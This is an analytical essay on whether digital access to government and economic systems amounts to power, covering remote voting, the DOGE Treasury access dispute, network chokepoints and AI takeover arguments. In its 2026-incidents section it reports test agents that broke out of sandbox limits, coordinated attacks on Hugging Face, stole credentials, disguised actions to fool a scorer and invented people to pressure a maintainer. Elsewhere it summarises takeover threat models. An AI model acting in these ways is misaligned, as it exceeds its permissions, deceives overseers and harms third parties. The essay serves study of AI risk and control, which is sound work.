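In March 2020, six days before an emergency session, the European Parliament's leadership changed its rules to let members vote by email. Members printed and signed an emailed ballot, then sent back a scan or photograph from their official address. The Parliament later built an electronic system, which it used to elect its president, Roberta Metsola, in January 2022. It has since gone back to voting in person. It also went back to Strasbourg, where the EU treaties require it to hold most of its full sessions, after more than a year in Brussels.

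Courts can take years to decide whether a remote vote was valid. In December 2022 the US House of Representatives passed a large spending act with more than half of the votes cast by proxy. Texas sued, arguing that the Constitution requires a majority of members to be physically present. A federal judge agreed in February 2024 and blocked part of the act in Texas. An appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2025.

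### Why did the Security Council's video meetings not count?

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, so its members care a great deal about what counts as a meeting. Under its rules, it meets at least once every 14 days, normally at the UN's seat. The UN Charter allows it to meet elsewhere, and it has met in Addis Ababa, Panama City, Geneva and Nairobi. *New Security Council Working Methods in the midst of COVID-19* (2020), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, suggests that a video meeting based in New York could arguably count as a meeting at the seat.

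Russia objected to remote meetings for legal and practical reasons, including the difficulty of interpreting between six languages at once. Until late March it wanted members to keep coming to the chamber. If members accepted that the matter was procedural, a resolution to allow remote meetings would have needed nine of the fifteen votes, and no member could have vetoed it. If anyone disputed that, the Security Council would have had to vote on whether the matter was procedural, and a permanent member could have vetoed that vote. The members preferred to compromise.

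Members of the UN Security Council held their first full meeting by video on 24 March 2020, but treated this and later video meetings as unofficial. At first they didn't announce, broadcast or keep records of the meetings, so the Council looked idle, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020) describes. From April, members broadcast the open briefings and the Council's president circulated the statements as official letters. Members were still discussing the same wars, but they could not formally adopt a programme of work because the meetings were unofficial.

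The Security Council used a separate written procedure for decisions. The president sent the draft resolution to all members, who had 24 hours to submit their votes. Anyone who missed the deadline counted as absent, so an email failure could in principle have prevented a permanent member from using its veto. The president announced the result by video within 12 hours of the deadline. Members agreed in advance that these resolutions would have the same legal status as those adopted in the chamber.

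The UN Security Council adopted four resolutions remotely in late March 2020. In May it held 30 meetings by video and adopted five resolutions, according to its *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (2020). It could still make binding decisions, although its video meetings had no official standing. In July it agreed on arrangements for meeting in person, which it used alongside the remote ones in August, according to a letter from the Council (2020).

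### Courts without courtrooms

During the Covid-19 pandemic, courts found it easier to hear lawyers remotely than to hold jury trials that way. The US Supreme Court heard arguments by telephone from May 2020. A law passed in March 2020 let federal judges hold some criminal hearings by video if the defendant agreed, including guilty pleas and sentencing in urgent cases, but not trials. That permission ended in May 2023. England and Wales also passed a law expanding the use of video links, but stopped new jury trials in March 2020 and restarted them that May in courtrooms rearranged to keep people apart.

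A few courts went further. In August 2020 a Texas court tried a speeding case before a jury on Zoom. A murder trial would be harder to hold this way, because US defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them and jurors at home may be looking at something else. Better software would not fully remove doubts about whether such a trial is fair or whether people would accept the verdict.

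### Who may touch the US Treasury's payments?

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays out more than $5 trillion a year for other federal agencies. An agency certifies that a payment is lawful, and the bureau sends it. In January 2025 associates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump had just created, sought access to the bureau's systems. According to press reports, David Lebryk, the senior career official responsible, refused a request to hold back foreign aid payments, saying the Treasury had no legal authority to stop payments an agency had certified. He left at the end of the month.

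Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then approved access to the payment systems for a small team, including Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer. Elez had a Treasury appointment, but nineteen states argued in court that his access was unlawful. On 8 February a judge temporarily barred political appointees and staff from outside the bureau, and later that month another judge kept most of the restrictions on DOGE's team. She relaxed them in April and May after the Treasury showed that it had vetted and trained the team's members. The people who could lawfully log in changed repeatedly over four months, although the payment systems stayed the same.

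Court filings show that, in the meantime, the Treasury briefly and mistakenly gave Elez permission to change a payment database he was only supposed to read. Officials found no sign that he had altered anything. They did find that he had emailed a spreadsheet containing personal information to two people at another agency without the required approval, a disclosure that no court order could undo.

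His access didn't let him decide what the government paid for. Foreign aid stopped because the president ordered a freeze and officials carried it out, and courts then had to consider whether the president had the authority to order it. With write access, a rogue engineer might have delayed or diverted payments for a time, which could seriously harm people waiting for pensions, but the government would still have owed them the money.

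In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It was one of several incidents that year in which AI agents gained access that nobody had authorised. Unlike Elez, the agent had no appointment that anyone could defend in court. Its access did not entitle anyone to money, but it did let the agent read the files, and withdrawing access afterwards can't undo that.

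Keeping secrets is the state function most vulnerable to unauthorized access, because officials can't undo a disclosure the way they can correct a false record.

### Who signs when an AI helps to decide?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said it would rid government tenders of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Diella does not meet the constitution's requirement that ministers be adult citizens, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

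Replacing an official with an AI system does not remove the people who can influence the result. In December 2025 prosecutors accused leaders of the state agency behind Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging tenders. The allegation does not concern the software, but the agency's staff would be well placed to influence what an AI minister sees and recommends.

A trial that began in six American states in January 2026 uses AI to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, a programme that insures older people. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, but the companies that run the reviews earn a share of the money they save. A clinician who has too little time and whose employer profits from refusals may approve the software's decisions with little independent review.

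In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including false quotations. In October they told a senator that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft the rulings. Because judges had issued them, the rulings had legal force until they were withdrawn. An AI can therefore have authority in practice whenever an official signs its work without reading it, although the official remains accountable.

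Software can also operate for years without legal authority. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with averages calculated from their tax records, and demanded repayment when the two differed. It wrongly collected about A$750 million from some 380,000 people before the government conceded in 2019 that the scheme had no proper legal basis. People paid because the letters came from the government, and most had no easy way to check the law.

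The UN's survey says officials must keep responsibility for decisions as governments adopt AI agents, according to Xinhua. It is hard to tell whether they do. Only 28 percent of countries systematically evaluate the results of their AI use, according to a summary of the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* in the newsletter isoclivecivic.

### What do governments keep off networks?

Some governments keep voting on paper because anyone can understand and recount a paper ballot. In the 2024 US election, about 98 percent of votes had a paper record, though machines did most of the counting. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which the voting machines then in use did not allow. Estonia accepts online votes but lets people replace them later, including with a paper ballot, in case they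 voted under pressure. Computers still hold voter lists and publish early results almost everywhere, so an intruder could cause confusion without altering any ballots.

Governments also separate their classified networks from the public internet. This protects them from remote attack but not from people who carry data in or out. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone brought it in on a USB stick. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US army analyst with legitimate access, copied hundreds of thousands of secret documents and gave them to WikiLeaks. An AI without a body would need a person to move the data for it, willingly or not.

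The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the most closely guarded in government. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. The president must confirm their identity to the military with codes printed on a card, and two officers in the control centre at a missile base must then act together. Each British prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who would open them if an attack had destroyed the government.

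Even when people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, they depend on computers. Orders travel electronically, and warning of an attack comes from sensors and software. In 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and officers ruled it out by checking with radar and satellite operators. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they said nothing as clear about the information a president would use to decide.

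### How much of the state can someone see, influence or decide?

Nobody has measured what share of state activity can be seen, influenced or decided through a computer. The UN scores services, the EU tests websites, and Britain's reviewers had to run a special survey because public bodies don't consistently track such data. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) comes closer because it covers the whole range of government work, but it scores 70 core functions on how well AI agents would suit them. A high score doesn't show that an agent could make its decisions binding.

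| Activity | What someone can do through a computer | What makes the result stand |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits | Nearly every step in a digital state | The legal power of the office that decides |
| Court cases | Filing, most hearings, drafting | A judge's order, and sometimes a jury in the room |
| Legislation | Drafting, debate, and voting if the rules allow it | Members' own votes, under rules they have adopted |
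| Elections | Voter lists, counting, publishing results | Mostly paper ballots |
| Policing and prisons | Records, dispatch, surveillance | Officers on the spot, acting within the law |
| Nuclear release | Warning and the transmission of orders | An identified leader and crews at the weapons |

In rich countries, someone with access to every government system could probably see most of what the state knows about its citizens and its money. That share is larger than the share of services with a digital option, because clerks type many paper forms into databases. No one has access to every system, however. In 2021 British public bodies had 44 different accounts and ways for people to prove their identity, and their systems often don't share data. This fragmentation wastes the public's time but also limits what an intruder can reach with one password.

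The share of government that someone could influence through a computer is probably larger than the share that can be conducted through one, because officials act on what their screens show them. A police officer may stop a car because a database lists it as stolen, and a border guard may turn away a traveller whose visa record is missing. Officers still carry out the physical act, and the error may last only until somebody checks, but by then the driver may have spent hours in a cell.

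The share that software can decide alone is much smaller. Germany, for example, has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a specific law permits them and the decision involves no discretion. Automatic tax assessments and speeding fines can be numerous, so even this share might look large in a simple count of decisions. Other cases fall in between, with a person signing what a computer has prepared. No government seems to publish how long its officials spend on each of these.

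## Does reaching much of the economy amount to power over it?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The people who wrote and released the update did almost none of the work in the industries it disrupted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't receive the correction, so staff spent days repairing them by hand.

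An activity's share of total work is therefore a poor guide to how much power it gives over the economy. Companies that clear payments, rent out computing power or update software employ few people, yet a mistake at one of them can stop thousands of other firms. By contrast, more than two fifths of India's workers farm, and hardly any of them could change the price of rice by acting alone.

Indian farmers had far more leverage when they acted together. From November 2020 they camped on the roads into Delhi for about a year, until the government agreed to repeal the three laws they opposed. Their share of the country's work was the same as before the protest. Copies of one AI system might coordinate much more easily than farmers can, so counting the tasks AI can do could understate its leverage. The count could also overstate it, because most tasks, like most farms, affect few other people.

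### How states use network hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how governments turn a small but central activity into power over other countries. Many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs have far more connections than other points. One hub is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. Banks join because other banks already use it, so each new member gives others more reason to join.

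Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or deny an adversary access to it, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. It could compel SWIFT to hand them over because the cooperative kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect many of Iran's banks, which remained cut off for almost four years.

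The United States used its position again in May 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, according to the article's opening, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *Networks* (2022). European governments objected and founded a company, INSTEX, to help their firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. New Paradigms Forum's *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* attributes this kind of failure to "exit costs", meaning that leaving the network would cost the other members so much that they may have no real alternative to obeying.

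According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub this way only if it has effective legal power over the hub and its own institutions and norms allow it to use that power. A digitally confined AI that broke into SWIFT would have access but meet neither condition.

Spying requires only access, so an intruder who could read SWIFT messages would learn what a government with a court order learns, until somebody noticed. Blocking a bank for long also requires authority. If an intruder cut off a bank, SWIFT's staff would reconnect it, probably within hours or days, but they couldn't reconnect the Iranian banks without breaking the law. An intruder could still do serious harm within hours, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

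Even a lawful chokepoint gives limited power. The sanctions cut Iran's oil exports steeply, but Iran did not accept new terms, and from 2019 it exceeded the agreement's limits on enriching uranium. Stopping someone from doing something is often easier than getting them to do what you want. An AI could cause damage with only the power to stop things, but to govern, or to keep itself running for decades, it would need people or machines to follow its instructions.

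### The case that digital reach is enough

Three arguments that AI could be powerful without a body make different assumptions about who seeks power and what they already have. They come from Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought.

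| | Karnofsky | Carlsmith | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks power | Hundreds of millions of AIs that cooperate | AI systems whose goals conflict with people's | A few people who control advanced AI |
| Money | AIs earn it by trading and research, then get more hardware | Skill in business brings power, and so might breaking into bank accounts | The plotters already control a company's or a state's funds |
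| Persuasion | Promises, deception and threats win allies | A skilled manipulator could swing an election | Plotters have fewer people to persuade |
| Hacking | AIs escape control on company servers and later disable other people's equipment | A system that can copy itself to new computers could spread widely | A group with sole use of the best AI could overwhelm others' defences |
| Recruited humans | Allies rent servers and buy property in their own names | People hand factories, companies and political campaigns to AI | AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse |

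In Cold Takes, Karnofsky reasons that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could shut down the servers by attacking the few places where most of them are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could safely run computers and build equipment. Human allies might provide it, or the AIs might secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. Once the AIs could do enough damage from their headquarters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

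He assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and cooperate to do it, and leaves the reasons for another essay. He uses the same assumption to answer people who expect competing AI systems to check one another, since rivalry between companies would not help if their AIs were on the same side. He expects some early incidents but doubts they would lead people to stop in time, because revolutions also have warning signs and still often surprise governments.

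Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks, but it doesn't require an enormous number of AIs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises, describes these as tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". They include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith adds that one narrow skill, such as hacking, could be enough to make a system very dangerous.

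However, Carlsmith treats the step from harm to lasting control as uncertain. The fourth of his argument's six premises includes AI systems doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the fifth is that their pursuit of power would go so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He gave the fifth a probability of 40 percent if the first four were true, so he thought it more likely than not that people would recover even from damage on that scale. He estimated the probability of all six premises being true by 2070 at about 5 percent, and later raised it to more than 10 percent.

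Davidson and his co-authors start with people who already have authority, such as a head of state or the head of an AI company. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems that a leader had made loyal to himself did the work of those soldiers and officials, nobody would be in a position to refuse.

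This argument doesn't depend on an AI having authority of its own. It is strong evidence that AI could increase the power of people who have authority, but weaker evidence about what an AI could do alone. Replacing soldiers completely would also require armed robots, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to an AI that can only send messages and run software. A leader could still use software to watch, select and direct human troops, which would reduce the number he had to trust.

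### The case that it is not enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability and power are separate. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. Companies can build a more capable system without giving it more power, for example by limiting its permissions, logging what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones.

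This is how careful employers treat new staff. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a contractor called Bob, whose employer pays him but keeps him out of the company bank account, and who has legal reasons not to steal. But he notes that these precautions depend on what Bob can do. If Bob were better at hacking, the employer might fail to keep him out and not know it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can limit a capable system's permissions in practice, and the incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to that question.

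A second objection is that governments enforce their decisions through people who are physically present. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, one of the most digital states in the world, and troops went to the National Assembly. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted to end it. Yoon gave way before dawn. The outcome depended on whether members could reach the chamber and how hard the soldiers would try to stop them, and access to the state's computers would not have settled either question.

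Soldiers and police act on what they see on their screens, so an AI that could falsify orders or records might direct them for a time. But people check surprising orders by telephone or in person. False records would probably work best when the errors were small and nobody had reason to check them, and worst for something as conspicuous as a coup.

Institutions can also undo many digital acts, though not the leak of a secret. But they work slowly, and if an AI made thousands of false changes a day, officials might take months to sort them from the genuine ones while honest people waited for payments.

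### Chips, power and buildings

AI systems run on chips that people make, in buildings that people guard, with electricity that people supply. Epoch AI's estimate of 250 million H100 chips for ten billion digital workers works out at about 40 workers per chip, and each chip uses up to 700 watts. For a population of 300 million, roughly the size Karnofsky has in mind, the chips alone would need

300 million / 40 = 7.5 million chips, and 7.5 million × 700 W ≈ 5.3 gigawatts

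That is about the output of five large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, potentially underground. Burying the computers might be possible, but hiding their power supply would be much harder. A million copies would need only 25,000 chips and about 18 megawatts, roughly what 15,000 American homes use. A population of that size could plausibly hide inside an ordinary data centre, particularly if a company believed the copies were working for it.

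The chip supply chain is also a network with hubs, which states have already used to restrict access. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of such chips to China, including chips made abroad with American technology. A government could use the same chokepoint to limit an AI's growth, but this would work slowly because it would block new chips without affecting those already installed.

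If hospitals, banks and armies all come to depend on the same AI systems, the people who control the data centres could still shut those systems down, but they would be reluctant to because they would be harmed too. European firms were kept from trading with Iran in the same way, by the losses they would have suffered from leaving a system they depended on. Karnofsky expects this kind of dependence on AI to arise simply because using it is profitable.

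### What agents reached in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack practice software. Many of the agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

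Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets within OpenAI, including credentials from the tool that monitors its security. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

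Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with its own AI tools, closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents lost access on 13 July, two days after they had entered the company's production systems. On 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents they were, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

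OpenAI was slower. On 19 July it received the alert that led to its investigation, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face, although one of its teams had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it locked away the main model responsible and paused some training.

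The attack may have ended partly by luck. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and it doesn't know why. Its investigation covered only the period up to 13 July, so it did not check OpenAI's account of the later intrusion into its own systems.

The second incident occurred during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

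| | Hugging Face | OpenAI's own systems | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | 9–13 July | May to 19 July | 25–28 July |
| What agents reached | Dozens of servers, credentials, some private data | Stored secrets and a research cluster | Public websites and real people's inboxes |
| What stopped them | Hugging Face's staff and monitoring | A security alert, then OpenAI's staff | A wary maintainer, then AISI's security team |
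| Lasting control | None found | None reported | None found |

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. These cases count against the view that a company can rely on restricting a capable system's permissions, since OpenAI had restricted its agents and they got far past the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had not applied several of the controls they recommend. OpenAI says that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran the same kind of test with the set-up and instructions its customers use. That is the company's own measurement of what agents tend to do, and it doesn't show that they would be unable to compromise infrastructure.

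The incidents are much weaker evidence about lasting control, because the agents do not seem to have been seeking it. METR concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer would mark their tests. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has publicly described an agent copying its own model to outside servers, which an AI would need to do to survive its developer shutting it down. Agents trying to stay hidden might have been harder to remove. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the records it studied, though only on a small scale and mainly to fool the scorer.

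Two test results suggest how agents might become harder to remove. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so ending a single run did not end the activity. In OpenAI's tests, one agent hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. Another agent with no authority to approve the attack then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated this as permission, a mistake people also make.

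### Could an AI persuade enough people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and several universities, measured how persuasive 19 language models were in conversations about political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate. The study recorded opinions, whereas an ally who rents a building for an AI has to act, and perhaps break the law, so its results are more relevant to elections than to recruitment.

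The maintainer's refusal in AISI's test is also weak evidence, since an agent could approach thousands of people. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help. The chance that at least one of a thousand people agrees is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But each approach also gives someone a chance to report it. If one person in ten reports the agent and the others ignore it, the chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is only

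0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

An AI would therefore need to choose its targets well, seem harmless, or rely on reports having no effect. Reports may well be ineffective, because people already ignore or delete most fraudulent messages, and police investigate few of the ones they hear about. A report matters much more if the company running the AI sees it and can stop the agent, as AISI did within an hour of its alert.

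### What would each side need to be true?

To turn digital reach into lasting power, an AI acting alone would need computers that nobody else could or would switch off, and either enough people to obey it or enough robots to do without them. It would have to hide until it had met both needs, and its copies would have to keep cooperating while people offered some of them reasons to defect. The agents in July cooperated well for a few days, although some refused to take part and others got in one another's way.

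The requirements are lighter when people are in charge of the AI. A head of government already has authority, money and buildings, and needs AI systems that will carry out orders officials would refuse. Whether that is possible depends on who sets the systems' instructions and whether anyone else can inspect them.

For the sceptics to be right, developers would have to monitor the most capable systems they use internally as closely as those they sell, which OpenAI had not done before July. People who control weapons, payments and power stations would have to confirm unusual instructions through a channel that an intruder couldn't also reach. Hospitals, banks and armies would need to keep enough staff and equipment to work without AI for as long as a shutdown lasted. A hospital can test this by switching off its AI systems for a day and seeing which wards can still treat patients.
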